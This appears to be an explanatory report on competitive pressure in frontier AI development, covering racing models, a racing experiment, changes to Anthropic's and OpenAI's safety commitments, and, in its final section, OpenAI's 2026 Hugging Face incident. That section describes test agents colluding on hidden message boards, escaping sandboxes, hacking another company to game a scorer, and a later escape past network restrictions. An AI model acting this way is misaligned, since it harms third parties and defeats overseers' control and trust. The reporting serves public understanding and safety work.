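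Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 of them to the Soviet Union's 4. An honest count might have prevented some of that buildup. Better information sped up the race after Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the Americans that a rival they had underestimated was just ahead of them. They launched a satellite of their own within four months. These cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

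In both models, teams that know no one's ability, not even their own, are never more dangerous than teams that know their own. This is little help in practice, since AI companies test their own models all the time.

### When two firms would hold back

Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change course at any moment. Each firm picks a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per year of a disaster that ends all their profits.

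Each firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

The simplest version has the same hazard, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, moving up at speed g along with the threshold, they run no risk and their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they live with the hazard. For a discount rate r, the two paths have these values, in years of current profit:

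both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% a year. The table also assumes a discount rate of 25%. The rate has to be above 20% here, because otherwise endless growth without a disaster would have infinite value.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
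|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 10.0 | racing only |
| 15% | 6.7 | 5.0 | racing or pacing |
| 30% | 6.7 | 2.9 | pacing only |

When the hazard of disaster is below 10% a year, both firms earn more by racing, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. They would accept a hazard of 9% a year, which adds up to a 36% chance of disaster within five years, because a disaster would cost them only their own profits. Other people might not accept that risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to hold back if they also counted the losses to society.

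Between 10% and 25%, both firms would rather pace, but racing can still be an equilibrium. The hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead, so if a firm slows down while level with a rival that is determined to race, it loses profits to that rival and gains no safety.

A firm in the lead has more of a choice. It can slow to the speed of the threshold until its rival catches up, which gives both firms a safe interval but means giving up its lead. While it waits, its own progress adds 25% a year to its profits instead of 50%. That sacrifice is worth making only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 25%. If both firms slowed down, each would give up only 10 points of growth, because it would regain the other 15 from its rival's slower progress. In one example with a rising hazard, a leader that slows down alone ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing.

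Above 25%, a leader would slow down even against a rival that never slows down, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with a faster-moving threshold give up less growth. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 4% and 10%.

The middle range is much like the stag hunt that Carlsmith described, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether the firms race or pace.

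The danger in this model is a state hazard, which comes from having an AI model of a given capability. A pause doesn't remove it, because existing AI models stay above the threshold until safety catches up. With a hazard of 15% in the worked example, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety needed less than about 15 months to catch up. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because by waiting they would lose too much growth and be exposed to the hazard for too long. This is a problem for plans such as Bostrom's, which hurry first and pause late, because a pause that comes too late may no longer be in the firms' interest.

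A step hazard, by contrast, comes from building a more capable model and ends when building stops. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that all the danger is of this kind and that a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and follow. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm is confident enough that its rival will never stop, this happens in every equilibrium.

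### What rivals can see of each other

Fudenberg and Koh represent companies' unreleased models with a lag L between building a model and releasing it, which is when the rival first learns of it. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret for a time L, gaining a lead of (1 − g)L by the time its rival finds out.

In the worked example, with a hazard of 15% a year, pacing survives lags of up to about 2.4 years. With a hazard of 11%, just above the cutoff, it survives lags of only up to about five months. With longer lags, each firm does better by cheating, so enough secrecy can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, as METR has done, could shorten the lag.

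Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises risk, but they modeled a different kind of information. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and a leader that finds a rival close behind can protect its lead only by taking fewer precautions. In the later model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can answer restraint with restraint. An inspector could provide this useful information, and less of the dangerous kind, by confirming that a company was keeping to a limit without revealing how good its models were.

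A company often can't warn about a dangerous capability without revealing its own progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses a laboratory that can issue such a warning only after observing verifiable evidence of the capability. The warning helps defenders prepare, but a competitor that learns from it how far the laboratory has got may bring forward its next investment. The most advanced laboratories lose most from being chased, so they stay silent more often. Rewarding them for reporting would produce more warnings, but each warning would be more likely to speed up the competitor. Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce this effect.

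In the companion model, faster detection can also eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early when trust is moderate. A firm that can soon confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. If detection gets even faster, the equilibrium returns.

### How much time racing costs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts dates on the difference between racing and restraint. The model covers the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates the programming side of AI research and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of that period to 1 at the end. The monthly hazard is

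λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard at each level of capability. The step hazard is k times the speed of progress, dF/dt, so it is zero during a pause. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

A company that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer at that level exposed to the state hazard. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only increase the danger.

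How much delay a slowdown brings depends on the share of computing power, x, that goes to capability research. The takeoff period T(x) follows from

e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

At full speed the research share x₀ is 50% and the period T₀ is 18 months. The exponent ε is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. Total compute doubles every six months, so research capacity grows at a rate γ that doubles it every twelve months.

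If a company halves its research share to 25%, it arrives only about four months later than it otherwise would, because it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Over 18 months capacity grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59. Capacity takes 22.1 months to grow that much. If computing power stayed constant, the same cut would stretch 18 months to about 25.

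In the main scenario, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning against a given rival by 2.5. Gan compares the research share each company would choose for itself with the common rule that would be best for all three together. The table also shows the results when just one of the reasons for racing is removed.

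| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Racing differs from the common rule because the companies compete for the prize and share the hazard. Under the common rule, they accept another month of delay if it lowers the sum of the monthly hazard over the whole period by 0.0025, which makes up for getting their money a month later. A racing company needs a reduction of about 0.083. It weighs only a third of the hazard its own research adds, which triples the requirement to 0.0075, and the chance of taking the prize from its rivals adds another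 0.075.

The gap of 69 percentage points between the two chances of catastrophe comes from two forces, the contest and companies' failure to count all the hazard they add. Removing the contest first closes 63 points of the gap, while removing it second closes only 27. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, its share falls to 44%.

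One company slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule. If it cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves, and most of it comes from shutting down one of three sources of danger rather than from slowing the other two. By the arrival-time formula, the rivals would finish after about 20 months, so one company's almost complete stop would delay the frontier by about two months.

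The number of competitors has a larger effect. Going from two racing companies to four shortens the race from 27.7 months to 14.6 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own hazard, companies may do less research as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

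Full openness would slow the race as much as the common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead. Each company's research would also raise everyone's capability, so each would weigh the whole hazard against the whole gain. Real publication falls short of this, since companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Still, published findings are a third kind of information, different from knowledge of a rival's capability or speed, because they give the rival the advantage itself.

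Better safety research makes the companies in Gan's model race harder. If it became 25% more productive and the companies kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms have a completely safe speed to keep to, and the progress raises that speed. Gan's companies have no such speed, so safety progress only makes going fast less risky. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and leaves each company free to choose its speed.

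Unlike the 69 months, the 18 months is an assumption, which Gan took from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues. Gan also assumed that there are three companies, that the chance of catastrophe is 75%, that a 40% chance would remain under strict safety rules, and that the hazard is split equally between state and step. The value of the prize is another assumption. Finally, Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and adjusted the strength of competition until they chose to. The exercise therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make companies race this fast, but it can't show that competition does make them.

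The 69-month result is strange because it requires companies to put just 0.06% of their compute into capability research for almost six years. This happens because each company in the model must choose one share and keep it, while a real rule could be strict at some stages and looser at others. The common rule also maximises the companies' own value, which leaves out the customers who would wait longer and the people a catastrophe would kill.

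The fit fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes racing companies settle on a 50% research share. It also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Companies can still race when the fit fails. With the contest at its original strength and a takeoff period of 12 months, they put every chip that safety work doesn't need into capability research and finish in 9.4 months.

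The direction of the results holds up better than the exact numbers when the assumptions change. If takeoff at full speed takes 36 months, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months, and removing the contest still closes most of the gap in risk. A modest cut in research gains little time in either case because growing computing power offsets much of the cut.

### An experiment with people

The companies in these models calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead tested how people behave in a race with simple rules. They recruited 471 participants online, put them in pairs and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a technology race and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately.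 Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

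When the maximum risk is high, two players who always play Safe do much better than two who always play Unsafe. Each safe player can expect 59 points, while each unsafe player can expect 27 with a maximum risk of 60% and 7 with a maximum of 90%. But someone who always plays Safe against an opponent who always plays Unsafe can expect only about 5. If players had to stick to one action, the 60% and 90% groups would both face a stag hunt, as the two firms do in the middle range of hazards.

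The players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. Their other main prediction, that a separate test of each person's appetite for risk would predict how they played, also failed.

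The gap between the 10% group and the other two was about a third of a standard deviation, usually considered a small to moderate effect. The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results and recruited it separately. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In an analysis that adjusted for such differences and left out the first round, the level of risk had no clear effect.

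The opponent's last move mattered much more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent chose Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern while exploring the data after their predictions had failed, but it remained in several versions of the main analysis.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). But after choosing Unsafe themselves, players were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

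A game like this can show how people respond to a rival when the rules and rewards are clear. It can't show that competition made them reckless, because everyone had a competitor and choosing Unsafe earned more points in every round anyway. Each player's risk of a setback was also their own, whereas a catastrophe in the models harms everyone. A player's Unsafe choices could leave the opponent with fewer points and no prize, but they never exposed the opponent to a setback, and losing the race even protected a player from one.

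Companies also differ from the players. They have boards, lawyers and investors, decide over months instead of within two minutes, and have far more than £2 at stake. The finding that people copy their rivals is the most likely to apply to companies, since researchers have seen the same habit in many other repeated games. Copying may encourage restraint as well as racing, because players were more likely to switch to Safe when their opponent had just chosen it.

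## Company safety commitments under competitive pressure

Some AI companies have promised in writing to hold back models that become too dangerous. Such a promise is easy to keep until it means falling behind a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their promises since 2023, and the changes show how far they have made their restraint depend on what competitors do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

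In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for training and releasing models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models that existed at the time. Level 3 was mainly for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons, and it required stronger safeguards.

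Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this perhaps the most notable part of its own policy. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to set the warning line a factor of six below the point of real concern, so that a model could not go from clearly safe to dangerous between two tests. If a model crossed the line before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which its partners would keep the models they already had.

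Under a footnote in the policy, Anthropic would also ignore other companies' models when judging how much danger its own added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If those models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

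### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The policy got a small test in February 2025. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create bioweapons. The model was days from release, competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

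The staff who test models for such dangers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz. They set up in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours to keep to the release schedule. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

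Anthropic kept its commitment in this case, which delayed the release by perhaps four days. The company's sales that April were running at $2 billion a year, or about $38 million a week, so the direct loss from releasing one model a few days late must have been small. The test also came out well. A bad result would have forced Anthropic to weaken the model, block some of its answers or hold it back until stronger safeguards were ready, and we would have learned much more about the commitment. The account of the decision comes mostly from Amodei. The delay affected a release, and there is no sign that Anthropic slowed the development of later models.

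The people doing the safety testing offered to hurry without being ordered to put the schedule first, and the chief executive had to overrule them.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, has much the same purpose as Anthropic's policy. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

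The changes included a new clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

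Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic already had a similar one. Under a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale is that Anthropic's models would then add only a little to the danger. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The only change Anthropic lists for version 2.2 concerns insider threats, so the footnote's clause must date from March 2025 or earlier, before OpenAI's.

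Anthropic's exception was in some ways looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI would wait for a rival to release something, while Anthropic could act when a rival was merely on track to reach the threshold. Anthropic also set no minimum for the safeguards that would remain. Its 2023 footnote had ruled out other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, but under the exception they might be one.

This reasoning is a problem because every company can use it. If one careless developer releases a dangerous model, a second and then a third can argue that their own models add only a little risk. Each may be right about its own model while the total risk keeps rising. OpenAI's requirement to check the overall risk offers some protection, though OpenAI does the checking itself.

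### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict requirements are now mostly recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its promises to delay development remain in an appendix and apply in two situations, both of which depend on competitors.

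| Version | When Anthropic promised to stop or delay | How rivals affected the promise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever the required safeguards were not ready | Not at all, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Training would pause until the required security was ready | Anthropic might lower the requirements if a rival ignored them |
| February 2026 | When it had a clear lead, or when every comparable rival had strong safety measures and it had not matched them | They determine whether the promise applies |
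| July 2026 | The same two situations, but it would "strongly consider pausing" in others | As in February |

Neither promise in the table applies when competitive pressure is greatest, which is when Anthropic is in a close race and even one comparable rival is careless. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay only until it no longer believes the lead is significant.

Both promises also cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic now defines roughly as those that could replace its research staff or that double the pace of AI progress by automating research. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, which is close to that threshold. Even if Anthropic decided that it had reached the threshold, it would have to delay as the leader only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would reach it soon.

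Anthropic gave competition as the main reason for the change. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

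Anthropic (2026) listed other problems when it announced the new policy. Its models had come close to some danger thresholds, and the available tests could not show whether they had passed them. Governments had moved slowly. The strongest security standard, which is meant to protect against the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites. Under the old policy, such a requirement could have meant a pause of unknown length.

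Those difficulties only partly explain the change. A company without competitors could wait until the tests improved and the security was possible. Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage when its competitors keep going. Competition therefore shaped the text, though Anthropic was preparing for a situation that, in its own words, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before keeping it would have required a long pause.

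Competition is less clearly the reason for the earlier revisions. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between routine tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin, because its methods could not measure such a margin reliably. It also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late. In May 2025, the month it first put the Level 3 safeguards into use, it narrowed the list of insiders those safeguards had to stop. It gave technical reasons for each change. A promise can weaken because it was badly designed, so treating every revision as a concession to competition would overstate competition's effect.

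*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the company had broken its commitments with the 2026 version, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Tegmark blamed the companies for the race they now give as their excuse. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

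In April, Anthropic added to its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company already is. In the 2023 text, it had told competitors, employees and customers in advance that it would stop, and they could have held it to that. Version 3.4, from July, was still the current policy in December.

### The money behind the dilemma

Company leaders describe their position as a prisoner's dilemma. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman says pacing AI as models get more capable is "in everyone's interest". Anthropic's new policy looks more like a stag hunt, if its promise to match careful rivals is sincere.

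The sums at stake have grown quickly. Anthropic's sales rate doubled in the four months to April 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, but it was still losing money because training is expensive. Investors had put in $14 billion by then. Amodei has said a leading model could eventually cost $100 billion to train, and he conceded that "You can't really fight the market head-on". About a year and a half later, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation more than 16 times its 2025 valuation of $61 billion.

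Spending commitments add to the pressure because a company that has agreed to build equipment on a large scale needs revenue to pay for it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI and the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to build 10 gigawatts of AI chips and networking equipment. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, and Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI.

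A company with large fixed costs is under pressure to sell something soon, but this pressure speeds up development mainly if the company expects customers to leave for a rival with a better model. It doesn't have to keep training stronger models, because the chips it uses for training can also serve paying customers. Anthropic's 2023 plan for a pause, for example, relied on partners keeping their existing models.

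Investors have reacted inconsistently to restraint. AI shares fell in September 2026, after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share offering. But Anthropic's shares jumped in late November when it announced a six-week delay to its next model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may treat a short delay at one company very differently from a slower industry, and a delay can also suggest that the model is unusually powerful. Still, the jump is evidence against the idea that shareholders punish every act of caution. The delay came nine months after Anthropic gave up its old promise to pause.

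### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company adopts a responsible practice, and people who care about it choose to work there. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

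His evidence is Anthropic's experience with thousands of candidates, which outsiders can't check. The company points to public evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and that some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against bioweapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require published safety frameworks.

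The timing fits, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. Its first policy drew on a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals were already developing, and on proposals from several governments. The British government was also promoting such policies at the time, so OpenAI and Google might have written theirs anyway. Evidence that recruits influenced a company would be that it adopted a practice after losing candidates for lack of it, while similar companies that lost nobody did not adopt it.

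Some evidence suggests that customers reward a principled stand. Atlas Daily, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. However, that dispute wasn't about slowing down. The Claude 3.7 delay was, but it happened privately, in a hotel room, so it could hardly have attracted customers at the time.

The race to the top seems to work best for practices that cost little compared with the goodwill they earn. Anthropic found the Level 3 safeguards affordable, and other companies copied parts of them. A long pause would cost far more, and the company would lose some customers to the rivals it hoped to influence. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is evidence of this limit. After two and a half years of setting an example, the company concluded that it could not meet the most demanding standards alone. The exceptions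 for rivals also work against the race to the top, since they allow a careless company to lower the standards of careful ones.

Amodei acknowledges another drawback of the strategy. A company has more influence over the others when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead. The matter can't be settled because nobody knows how fast the others would have moved without Anthropic.

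### Whether competition sped up a release

Rivals often release models within weeks of each other, but this is weak evidence that competition sets the timing. They may have received new chips at the same time or discovered the same training method. Competition also doesn't guarantee speed. In early 2025, when competition was intense, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all fallen behind their projected dates for their largest models, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

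Records showing that a company moved a release earlier in response to a rival would be convincing evidence that competition sped up that release. For example, a company might have planned a release for 20 March, then decided on 2 March, the day after a rival's launch, to release on 6 March and skip two weeks of scheduled tests. Researchers could also check across many releases whether testing was shorter when a rival had just launched a model, allowing for how new and how capable each model was. Showing that competition sped up development too would require similar evidence about training, such as a run that began early or received more chips in response to a rival.

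None of the three cases includes evidence of this kind. The recorded date change for Claude 3.7 was a delay, and nobody outside the company knows whether competition had already made the original schedule too tight. The two companies' clauses show what they might do, but they don't record a change of date. The Decoder comes closer, mentioning reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. But OpenAI had also automated part of its testing, so the shorter reviews could be more efficient, less thorough, or both.

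The companies' own rules may produce better evidence. OpenAI has to announce any use of its clause. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high and gives its rivals' actions as part of its reason for going ahead, it must describe those rivals in the report and explain how they affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic may redact parts of the public version.

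## The Hugging Face incident and other accidents that slowed a technology

In August 2026, OpenAI decided that an unreleased model might have reached "Critical" capability, the level at which its safety rules require safeguards even during development. Less than three weeks earlier, the company had discovered that its own agents had broken into another company's computers. OpenAI slowed down after both events, and some of the delay that people blame on the accident would have happened without it.

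### The incident

The agents' main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full abilities, so it left off many of the safeguards it gives to models that customers use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution.

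*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best count of the agents. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. They got past the controls by finding and combining software flaws, some of them previously unknown.

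The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had already found a shortcut to the hidden codes, but they assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face, another company, to look for records that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent in a training run using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Leaders responded on 5 July after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, but they didn't realise how significant this was. Their team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's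 servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

The alarm came eight days after the break-in and almost ten weeks after an agent left the first message in May. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

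Two of the outside investigators came from METR and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They concluded that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. The agents thought it would help everyone on the board cheat, and they also tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly took part. A few refused, and one wrote that the board's activity was "clearly unethical".

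According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Redwood regarded this as score-seeking and did not see a longer-term scheme by the model. That makes a short pause easier to defend, since a company might correct a habit of cheating within weeks. But Wijk and colleagues mainly studied 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned fixes, so their report couldn't establish whether it was safe to resume training.

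### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the rest of the work piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes the two-week pause, starting in late July, in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. Other research and product work continued. OpenAI also held off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.

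The other problem was Astra, OpenAI's next major model, which was not involved in the attack. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused all Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules, and many of those jobs were still paused on 18 August.

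By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports a test based on the July incident, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that only businesses got it at first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems.

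Less than three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. This escape was much smaller than July's, and OpenAI caught it much sooner. Its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers within another three, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But OpenAI had announced its improved controls only a month before. The escape suggests they were insufficient, as Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

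OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During the halt, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the halt at 11 days, counting from the day of the escape. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to pause to 25 September, which would make the halt six days. The longer figure is more likely, because an OpenAI researcher commenting on the announcement wrote that use of the most capable models "remains stopped". OpenAI also lost some completed work, because it abandoned the training run in which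 the agent had escaped. It planned to begin a new run with more alignment training.

| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
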